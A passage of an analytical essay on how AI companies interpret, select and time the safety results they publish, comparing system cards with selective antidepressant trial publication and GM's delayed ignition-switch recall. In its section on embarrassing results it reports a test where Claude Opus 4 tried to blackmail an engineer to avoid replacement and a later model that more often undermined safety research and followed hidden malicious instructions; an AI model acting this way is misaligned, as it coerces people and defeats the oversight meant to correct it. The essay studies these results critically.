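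The definition must also specify whether to count the whole increase or only the part that AI caused. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. By that guess, if the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone has multiplied it by 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. A company would therefore stay below the threshold if it reported AI's contribution (1.8) instead of the overall pace (2). On Cotra's reading, the overall pace counts, provided that AI is plausibly the cause.

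The staff's estimate of 12 looks absurd beside these figures, but Cotra shows how it could fit them. New research methods are only one source of progress, alongside the growing amount of computing power used for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, research has to go perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Research in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, its speed is proportional to

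√(labour × experiments).

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because improvements get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR treats the staff polls as weak evidence. Still, the calculation suggests that AI could multiply each researcher's work several times over before a threshold based on overall progress is crossed.

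### How the threshold changed

Before Anthropic measured the pace of progress, it asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes. When models began to pass the tests meant to answer this, the company relied on a survey of its staff. By February, this judgement had become more subjective than Anthropic liked.

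Anthropic then revised its policy four times by July, according to its published list of versions. The latest revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. That report has separate sections on the updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons (Anthropic).

A suspicious reader would see a company replacing a threshold it could no longer deny crossing with one it could still deny. Cotra's calculation adds to the suspicion, since overall progress might not double until long after AI could do much of a junior researcher's job.

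But the old threshold had faults. In May, METR criticized the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR also asked for leading indicators, which would give earlier warning than a staff survey. The new threshold addresses the first problem because it is based on the pace of progress, and the private August report used the kind of indicators METR had requested. It is unclear whether METR's criticism caused either change. The new threshold is also closer to what people fear, because a sudden acceleration would be dangerous whether or not any model could do a particular job.

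Anthropic's later disclosures count against the suspicion that it chose the new threshold to avoid ever crossing it. In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra argued that it already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that four days later Anthropic told investors it had now determined that it met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

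The system card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated one day before the filing in which the company reported crossing the threshold. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The July wording covered expected as well as observed progress, so the company could in principle have reached the same conclusion in August if it already expected the pace to double. The August sentence about a factor of two described the speed-up so far.

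The readers were also different. A company can be liable to investors for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus, which gives it a reason to disclose when in doubt. Investors may also welcome news that AI is doubling a company's rate of progress. METR had published its assessment five days before the filing. Any of these could have influenced the timing, or Anthropic may simply have received new data.

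### Results a company would rather not report

Companies do not always soften results that hurt them. In the August report, Anthropic raised another of its ratings, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions), from "very low" in February to "low". Most press coverage led with this finding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also disclosed that it has an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2 and has no plans to sell.

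The change is good evidence that the review could produce an unwelcome answer, but limited evidence that the rating moved far enough. "Low" still reassures most readers, and the ratings are so vague that two people could agree on every fact and disagree about which applies. A move from "low" to "moderate" would have been a much harder test.

OpenAI went further with its model GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in the safety framework OpenAI published in April 2025. The level below it calls for adequate safeguards before release, and Critical also calls for them during development. The rating therefore placed more demands on OpenAI than a lower one would have. By giving it, OpenAI also told customers and legislators that the model could be a dangerous weapon.

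OpenAI may have had other reasons to be frank. Security firms might pay more for a model that can find flaws nobody else has found. A lower rating would also have been risky if the company expected a government institute to test the model and publish the results. Banks seldom face that problem, because one borrower's default rarely shows that an estimate was wrong. The rating shows that a developer will sometimes accept a burdensome conclusion about its own product, but it may be weaker evidence of how developers treat results that outsiders can't check, such as the speed of research inside a company.

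### Honest and convenient revisions

Companies sometimes have to revise their thresholds. Nobody knew in 2023 exactly which abilities would make an AI model dangerous, and a company that never changed its first guess would end up testing for the wrong things. But companies can give a respectable reason for almost every revision, so having one is little evidence that the revision was needed.

A company's reason for excluding bad results should apply equally to the results it liked. Excluding the three failed heaters that were full of pet hair would lower the engineer's failure rate from 10% to 2.7%. But if 27 of the heaters that passed were also full of pet hair, and pet hair counts as misuse, the company should exclude all 30. That would leave one failure in ten heaters, which is 10% again. In that case, the rate fell to 2.7% only because the company applied the pet hair rule to the failures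 alone.

The same check applies to estimates of research speed. A company that discounts a high estimate because its benchmarks are unreliable should also have discounted a low estimate from the same benchmarks. A company that changes the comparison period should also report the result for the old period.

A company that changes the threshold itself can report its result against both versions. The heater company could write that 10% of heaters failed, exceeding its old limit of 5%, and explain why it now considers 12% acceptable. Customers might think the reasons are terrible, but they would know what had happened. Anthropic does part of this. It publishes a marked-up copy of its policy showing every change since the previous version, and the August report still discusses how close its models are to replacing its technical staff. Stating plainly whether the July models would have crossed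 the February threshold would be more useful than either.

A company may have an honest reason to revise a threshold just after a bad result, because a threshold's faults often become obvious only when a result comes close to it. Until then, nobody has much reason to argue about exactly what "entry-level researcher" means. An honest series of revisions could also all favour the company, since a company that knows little about a danger may sensibly start with a strict limit and relax it as it learns more. It would be hard to find an innocent explanation if a company relaxed its limits whenever its products were about to exceed them and left them alone otherwise, even when it had learned just as much.

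## Which results reach the published safety report

After a company interprets its results, it chooses which to publish. Outsiders can seldom judge that choice because they don't know what the company left out. The best measurement of this selection comes from medicine, because American drug companies must tell a regulator about trials that may never appear in a journal.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

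A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register every trial it plans to cite in its application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company states in advance how it will measure and analyse the results, and later submits them with the raw data. Doctors mostly read about trials in journals. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's records with the journal articles for 12 antidepressants. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials involving 12,564 patients and searched for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer.

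| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The journal articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, with an average effect of 0.41 instead of 0.31 on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Each drug still worked better than a placebo when the researchers combined all its trials, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit.

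Because the FDA's list included every trial, the researchers could see which ones were missing from the journals. The list also recorded the main measure each company had chosen beforehand, so they could see that 11 articles had put a different, more flattering result first. Nine of the 11 left out the disappointing result on the original measure. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which extended the analysis to 105 trials, points out that nobody could have detected such switches without the FDA's reviews.

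The list couldn't show whether companies had never submitted their bad results or journals had rejected them. The number of unpublished trials also depends on what counts as publishing. Turner and colleagues ignored articles that covered several trials at once. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* counted those articles and found that only nine of the 74 trials were completely unpublished, while 23 had appeared only in pooled articles. But for most of those 23, no article gave the trial's own result on the question it was designed to answer.

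The bias had shrunk by the time Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials without a positive result, up from 11% in the earlier study. Reporting varied widely between drugs. Both of vilazodone's positive trials were published, but none of its five negative ones were. Journals accurately reported all four of vortioxetine's negative trials, and the drug still won approval. The unpublished vilazodone trials may have been easier to leave out because they had no entry in a public registry, whereas all of vortioxetine's trials did.

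### How a system card is put together

Readers of a system card usually have no list of the tests the developer ran, so they can only look for gaps by comparing the card with what a complete one would contain. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, did this for three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the reports with STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know about tests for chemical and biological dangers. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

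The researchers had picked three of the most detailed reports available. Yet OpenAI's description of one test met only 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, even counting partial successes, and its description of another met eight of 22. No test in Anthropic's report met more than 11 of 23, and none in Google's met more than five of 19. All three reports failed seven of the criteria entirely. These numbers measure how well the companies described their tests, not whether they ran others. The gaps do show how much discretion a developer has at each step in producing a report.

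The selection of results begins when a company chooses its tests. OpenAI tested o3 on solving problems in virology experiments, using multiple-choice questions with one right answer. Both o3 and an older model, o1, scored 59%, which suggests that the new model was no more dangerous. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which a model has to pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format could probably no longer distinguish good models from better ones. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so there is no sign that OpenAI was avoiding the harder one. But readers also needed to know that other formats existed and could give a different result.

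Sometimes a safety report omits a whole subject. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tabulated which tests eight developers reported for their main models in late 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported testing whether a model could do AI research by itself. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI reported tests for hacking but not for this. Almost every entry for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned". Anthropic was clearer about one gap, and its entry for chemical weapons records that it ran no tests. To detect an omission, a reader needs a list of every test the developer ran or considered, with its reasons for dropping any.

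The developer also has to decide which of the many versions produced during training to test. One from a month before release may be weaker than the one customers get. Safeguards can also lower scores. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test, so readers learn little from its score about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. For this reason, Anthropic ran some of its biological tests on variants trained to help with any request. A card should therefore list the exact version behind each score and the safeguards that were on.

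A safety report should also disclose whether the test questions were in the model's training data. If they were, the model may look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and may look safer than it is on a test of good behaviour. None of the 13 companies that Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* disclosed enough about this.

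Testers then have to draw out the model's abilities with good prompts, useful tools and enough computing time, which AI researchers call *elicitation*. A developer has good reason to do this well when it wants to advertise how well a model writes software, but in a test for dangerous abilities, a half-hearted attempt produces the more convenient result. A low score could mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers didn't try very hard. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that its results were only a lower bound on what the model could do, but none of the three reports fully described the elicitation. Readers need to know the prompts, tools and time limits, and ideally see evidence that more effort had stopped raising the score.

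A score also needs something to compare it with. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six sets of questions about biology and chemistry. This showed that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six sets and plausibly matched them on the others, though on one of the six the experts had taken a harder version of the test, which favors the model. Still, the same results are far more alarming when compared with expert scores than with those of earlier Gemini models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting checklist, calls for developers to explain which choices of data, prompts and scoring make their comparisons fair.

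Models don't give the same answer every time, so the developer must decide how often to repeat a test and which result to report. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A single attempt will probably fail, and an average of 5% sounds low. But the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a criminal can try 20 times. The developer could truthfully report that the model failed, that it succeeds 5% of the time, or that it will probably succeed at least once in 20 attempts. Readers need the number of attempts and successes to tell these results apart.

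Finally, the developer turns its scores into a claim about safety. None of the three reports stated precisely which results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest by publishing a threshold for each test, though it didn't explain how the tests combined. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally. If a report doesn't specify which results would change its conclusion, the developer can call a model safe after almost any set of scores, and readers can't tell whether the scores affected that conclusion.

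The companies' safety frameworks seldom fill this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe", which a company can interpret after seeing the result.

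### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Researchers could measure selective reporting directly on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now called Arena, because the testing took place on a public website. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers identified private models partly by asking the models who had made them, so the count may not be exact. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

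Trying many versions of a model raises the best score even if they are all equally good. On Arena's scale, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64% of the time. If 3,000 people vote on a model, chance alone typically moves its score by about six points. The luckiest of 27 identical models would score about twice that far above the average, or 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the luckiest would score about 22 points too high. Neighbouring models in the ranking can be a few points apart, so luck could move a model up several places without any improvement.

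Meta's versions differed, and finding the one people like best is a good reason to test 27. The winner's score then mostly reflects how much people like it. But this helps customers only if they get that version. In April 2025 Meta took second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked around 32nd when the site's operators added it.

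After that episode, the operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they updated their rules. In response to the study, they disputed the size of the effect and defended private testing, which they kept, but they agreed to change how the site chooses which models to show. The leaderboard still has influence. Its April 2026 rankings helped the Future of Life Institute decide which companies' safety practices to grade.

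Arena measures popularity, so none of this proves that developers select their safety results in the same way. It does show that they will run many tests and publish only one when the rules allow it. Outsiders found this out only because they could query the unreleased models, which they usually can't do to check a company's biological weapons tests.

### How much the reports leave out

Broader audits find that safety results are often missing. For the AI Agent Index, researchers looked for 45 pieces of public information on each of 30 leading AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software for their users. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) reports that they found nothing for 198 of the 1,350 items, or about 15%. The gaps were much larger for safety. Agents that browse the web were missing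 64% of the safety information, and the entries for 25 of the 30 agents included no internal safety results.

Only four agents had their own system card. Many developers instead relied on a card for the underlying language model. That card may be accurate, but it can't cover dangers that come from connecting the model to a browser and a credit card. The heater company similarly tested new heaters and let customers assume the result applied to old ones. Developers disclose much more about what their agents can do than about safety, which Leon Staufer, who led the index, sees as a weak form of "safety washing". Ordinary marketing would produce the same imbalance, since most customers want to know what a product does.

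Some evidence suggests that customers put little pressure on developers to disclose more about safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, analysed the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Almost all had a model card, and about three-quarters had some safety information, but popular models weren't documented any better than less popular ones. The study counted safety-related words, which is a crude measure, and some cards contained only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no test to support it. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that careful customers avoid models with little safety information.

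Wan and colleagues found that companies had become less open overall. They scored each company on 100 kinds of information, including training data, safety tests and the effects of its models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers set stricter standards for several items and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. Among companies in both editions, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer, which the stricter standards could easily explain. Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Changes in scoring cannot explain why a few companies stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

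IBM scored 95, so near-complete disclosure is possible for at least one company. The five best-known developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored in the middle. The researchers suspect these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, transparency rankings can get companies to publish a respectable amount, probably starting with whatever is easiest to disclose.

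The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, ranging from whistleblowing to military contracts. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For risk assessment, the category closest to what a system card contains, the top three companies all got a C+.

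These grades depend largely on what companies choose to publish, so a bad result that a company never mentions can't lower its grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful. It also acknowledges that a company with poor safety practices is hard to distinguish from one that merely discloses little. It sent the companies a questionnaire to fill some of the gaps, but only five of the nine replied.

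Reports on tests by outsiders also have gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports, some by developers and some by independent bodies, from zero to two on how fully they covered various topics. The reports averaged 1.30 for discussing their limitations, but only 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for disclosing who chose and paid the testers. When outside experts report finding no serious danger, readers also need to know how long they had and whether they tested the full model or a restricted one.

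Even a detailed system card can be hard to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card for these two 2026 models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results because those results depended on Anthropic's private testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The OpenAI and Google cards had similar problems, and Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into training.

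Simula also criticized Anthropic for a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without the user's knowledge. The safeguard may improve security, but it also makes outside checks harder, because a researcher who repeats a test on the public model could mistake the safeguard's effect for the limit of the model's ability.

### Innocent reasons for leaving things out

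A developer could have good reasons for many of these gaps. Some details are dangerous to publish. A sample question from a test on biological weapons might help someone build a weapon, and none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues studied included a sample from its tests. Other details are commercially valuable, such as the methods for getting the best performance out of a model. Developers also work to deadlines, and a team that finishes its tests a few days before release may have no time to write them up properly. STREAM didn't exist when the three companies wrote their reports, so they may not have thought to include everything it lists.

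These reasons explain some omissions much better than others. Danger is a good reason to leave out the name of a virus, but the developer can black out the name and print the rest of the question, as OpenAI did in an earlier report. Neither danger nor trade secrecy explains why a report would omit the number of questions in a public test, or how well human experts did, when the test's creators have already published both. If a detail has to stay secret, the developer can show it to an independent expert who publicly vouches for it, and STREAM gives credit for this.

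Deadlines better explain missing details of that kind. The three companies also tended to leave out different things. On the virology test, for example, Google gave the statistical uncertainty but not the experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. If every company had been hiding whatever looked bad, their reports would probably have had more similar gaps, so it seems more likely that the three teams were busy and had no common standard.

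But a rushed team should leave out good and bad results about equally often. In the antidepressant trials, 97% of the positive results reached the journals intact, compared with 8% of the others, and a shortage of time can't plausibly explain that gap. The audits of system cards contain no such comparison, because nobody outside the companies knows what the missing results were. In the o3 and Gemini examples, the missing information would have made the model look more dangerous. But Reed and colleagues chose those examples to show why their checklist matters, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often omissions favour the company.

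### Cards that report embarrassing results

System cards also contain unflattering results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. The card for Mythos 5 included tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found the new model about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research it was supposed to help with. The new model was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading, and it handled the risk of self-harm less well.

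A company might publish embarrassing results because it is honest, or because it wants readers to trust the rest of the report. How much this reveals about the company depends on how likely a less honest one would be to publish the same results. Suppose half of all developers are honest and publish 90% of their embarrassing results, while the less honest half publish only what suits them. If a result would do little damage, the less honest developers might publish it 60% of the time. A reader who sees it should raise the probability that the developer is honest from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the result is so damaging that less honest developers would publish it only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%.

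The blackmail result was probably one of the less damaging ones to publish. It made headlines around the world, but the scenario was invented, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The story may even have helped the company by making its model seem clever and its testers thorough. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity is stronger evidence, because that rating brought obligations. The sevenfold increase falls in between. It suggests that the new model was worse in a way that matters for safety, but an outside institute ran the test and might have published the result itself, so leaving it out would have been risky.

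A company can also publish a result without drawing attention to it. Simula concluded that Anthropic had reported the declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that the company was presenting the model as better than the evidence showed. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The criticism is fair, since many people read only the summary of a long report. Two of the antidepressant articles similarly placed the failed main result behind more flattering ones. But Simula could make this criticism of Anthropic only because the company had published the numbers. If critics are harshest on the companies that disclose the most, other companies may disclose less.

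Honesty and self-interest can also both favor publishing a bad result. Researchers may think people should know about it, and managers may agree to publish because it makes the company look trustworthy. Readers can rarely separate these motives, but for many purposes they don't need to, because the information is useful either way. Publishing a result also makes it easier to notice when later reports leave it out. Simula compared Anthropic's new card with the previous four and found that the company had stopped disclosing certain details about test material in its training data. Readers of the next card can likewise check for the sevenfold figure and ask about it if it is missing.

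## How reviews affect when the public is told

In one version of the heater story, the company publishes its bad result in April, after it has sold the winter's stock. The result is accurate and complete, but it comes too late for anyone who bought a heater that winter. A review can cause such a delay by itself if the law requires a company to report a defect only after concluding that one exists.

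Suppose the heater company has five days to report a defect after deciding that one exists. The engineer finds the four heater failures in October. Her manager asks whether dust is the cause, which takes until December to answer. He then asks how many old heaters are affected, and finally which repair would be cheapest. By then it is April. All three questions are sensible, and the company hasn't broken the five-day rule, because it hasn't yet decided that there is a defect.

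One way to judge such a delay is to ask whether any answer to the remaining question could make a warning unnecessary. More tests might do so by showing that the four failures came from a faulty test rig, but learning the price of a repair could not, because the price has no bearing on whether old heaters are dangerous.

### A deadline that starts with a vote

American carmakers must report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that it is "safety related". At General Motors (GM), only a committee of three vice presidents could make that decision, and no employee could report a defect to NHTSA until the committee had made it. GM admitted this in its 2015 settlement with prosecutors, which is attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

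The case concerned an ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars. The switch turned so easily that a driver's knee could knock it out of position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from working.

| Period | What GM did | Result |
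|---|---|---|
| November 2004 to March 2005 | First of six engineering inquiries in five years | No action, because no repair made "an acceptable business case" |
| From May 2005 | Second engineering inquiry | Engineers chose a better key, then dropped the idea |
| Summer 2005 | Safety investigators studied cars already on the road | They saw no safety problem and GM sent dealers a bulletin |
| May 2007 | Investigators entered the airbag failures into the recall process | No follow-up |
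| July 2011 to May 2012 | New investigation, after GM's lawyers pressed for one | Engineers traced the failures to the switch |
| May 2012 to October 2013 | Meetings outside the recall process, and a study by a hired expert | No recall |
| November 2013 to January 2014 | Formal recall process | Recall |

The three vice presidents voted for a recall on Friday, 31 January 2014, and GM told NHTSA the following Friday, the last day permitted if the deadline ran from the vote. But in the settlement GM admitted to being about 20 months late, counting from the spring of 2012, when some of its employees, including its safety director and the lawyer who advised engineers on recalls, knew that the switch could disable the airbags.

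### What GM's engineers misunderstood

For most of the decade, confusion explains the delay better than concealment. GM hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why the recall had taken so long, and his team interviewed more than 230 people. In his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014), he explained that the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 didn't realize that turning the key would disable the airbags. They thought a stalled car was an inconvenience, so they debated whether a repair was worth the money and rejected an improved key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

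GM had a committee that should have caught this mistake. It included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that someone would notice when a problem in one part affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas's finding that the switch passed through an "astonishing number of committees" and that it was "impenetrable" who had decided anything.

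Poor records made the decisions even harder for the next group of investigators to trace. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes Valukas's finding that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want them to. Valukas called this belief an urban myth, though GM had trained some employees in 2008 on words to avoid in writing.

One engineer made the confusion worse. He had approved the original switch although it fell short of GM's own specification, and in 2006 he authorized a stronger one without changing the part number. Investigators later couldn't understand why the airbag failures stopped with newer cars when the switch was apparently the same. When one of them asked him in 2012 about changes that might explain this, he denied there were any. His denial was concealment, at least in effect, but it also misled GM.

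Confusion explains only part of what GM did before 2012. In 2005 a manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to dealers to avoid NHTSA's attention. He may still have believed that stalls were harmless, as many at GM did. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group critical of GM, quotes Valukas's explanation that employees expected drivers to be able to steer a stalled car to the roadside. That belief became much harder to defend in March 2010, when GM recalled Cobalts over an unrelated fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect even without other failures.

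### Twenty months of getting ready

In spring 2012, GM engineers visited a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault in old Cobalts. One of them noticed how easily a key turned, so they bought fishing scales at a bait and tackle shop to measure the force. They returned in May with better equipment and confirmed that, in most of the cars they tested from the 2003 to 2007 model years, the ignition switch turned with less force than the specification required.

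GM's investigators promptly put the switch into the recall process in 2005, when they thought it was a nuisance, but kept it out in 2012, when they knew it could kill people. An executive who oversaw some of the later meetings said their purpose was to work out the best repair and exactly which cars to recall, since GM already knew the cause. Some employees also wanted enough spare parts and a full explanation for NHTSA of why newer cars were unaffected.

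No answer to these questions could have removed the need to recall the cars already known to be dangerous. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* similarly describes those cars as "certainly destined for recall". In April 2013, a lawyer for a dead driver's family produced X-rays showing that GM had changed the switch. GM hired an expert for that lawsuit, and its own investigator understood that he should pause his work until the expert had finished. That June, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec after the airbag in his 2007 Cobalt failed to open.

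Two days after the switch finally entered the recall process, GM told NHTSA that decisions took an average of 13 days from that stage. The decision on the switch took 87 days. The director of the recall process objected to announcing a danger before GM could repair the cars. Her concern was reasonable, since owners would have had to keep driving cars they knew were unsafe. But a warning would have let them at least take the heavy items off their key rings, as GM had advised in 2005.

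GM admitted that employees delayed the recall until it could "fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem. The admission is good evidence that the delay was deliberate, but not that anyone planned to hide the defect forever. Prosecutors also alleged that the employees feared harm to GM's business. Congress had set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline, so prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from its regulator and with wire fraud. GM paid $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM kept to the agreement.

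Valukas had earlier found "a pattern of incompetence and neglect" but no intentional effort to conceal the problem. Lawyers for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt, thought GM's documents contradicted him, according to ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*. Valukas was also not independent of GM, which had hired his firm, and the settlement names him among GM's lawyers. The settlement's admissions deserve more weight than his findings on the last 20 months because GM made them against its own interest. The two accounts mostly agree on the earlier years.

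### Do managers generally sit on bad news?

Researchers rarely get documents like those GM had to hand over, so they look for signs of delay in share prices. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, reasoned that managers who save up bad news will eventually have a lot of it to announce at once. Suppose a company learns something every month that should move its share price by 1%. If managers release good news as it arrives but hold bad news until they have three pieces to release together, a good announcement will raise the price by 1% and a bad one will lower it by 3%.

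Researchers compared investors' reactions to changes in dividends and to managers' earnings forecasts, and found that prices fell more on bad news than they rose on good news. They concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. Investors reacting more strongly to bad news could also explain the difference. NYCU's *The Effect of News*, a short review of their paper, reports that the researchers tested and rejected four main rival explanations, but objects that their method still assumes investors interpret announcements correctly.

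The gap between share-price reactions to good and bad news shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, an American rule that stops companies from telling favoured investors important news before everyone else. This doesn't necessarily mean that the rule reduced the delay in releasing bad news. A chief executive can obey it by telling nobody, as one researcher points out in Terry College's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*. A later study by that researcher and colleagues found that companies had also changed how they made forecasts, and that earlier work had overstated the rule's effect by ignoring this change. The gap could also have shrunk because good news stopped leaking, so its announcement moved the price more, even if managers held back bad news for as long as before.

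More basically, researchers can't see what managers know. Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019) say in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* that earlier evidence conflicts for this reason. They estimated hidden bad news from unusually heavy short selling, in which traders bet that a share price will fall. Companies with more of this short selling disclosed less bad news, which suggests that their managers were withholding some. This tendency was weaker where the risk of lawsuits was higher and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price. A company can therefore have legal reasons to disclose bad news early as well as legal reasons to withhold it.

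Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, in *How often do managers withhold information?*, used companies' annual earnings forecasts to estimate how common withholding is. In their model, something other than strategy prevents disclosure in 35 of every 100 cases. In the other 65, managers withhold what they know 17% of the time, or in about 11 cases. Investors therefore see silence in 46 cases, and managers are hiding something in 11 of them, or 24%. On these estimates, silence is usually innocent, much as in Dye's model of sellers who may not have looked.

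This research all concerns financial news, so its percentages can't be applied to safety defects. An earnings forecast also has a natural deadline, because the company will soon have to report its actual earnings. There is no such deadline for disclosing a dangerous switch, and the defect may come to light only when somebody takes two switches apart to compare them.

### Safety reports that arrive after the model

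Some system cards have come out after the models they describe. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that the card was still missing on 9 April, a week after a Google spokesperson told them it was "forthcoming". In 2023 Google had promised the White House to publish a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. OpenAI's system card for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, also came out weeks after the product.

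The Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before releasing it. If so, the company had at least some results when the model went on sale, and the delay was in publishing them. Staff may have needed time to write the report and get it approved. A company might also prefer journalists to write about a launch before they can read about the model's dangers. Google later published a report, one of the three that Reed and colleagues scored for detail, and their findings give no reason to think a particularly bad result delayed it.

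OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. This is consistent with the 2023 promise, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art. But the promise left OpenAI to decide whether its model qualified, much as GM decided when a defect existed.

These cases show late and missing reports, but they don't show that any company timed a report to suit its contents. GM's employees explained their reasons in emails and interviews, and no comparable evidence is public about these releases. Comparing many releases could help show whether results affect timing. If the cards with the worst results also tended to be the most delayed, a shortage of writing time would be a poor explanation for the delays, unless bad results also take longer to write up.

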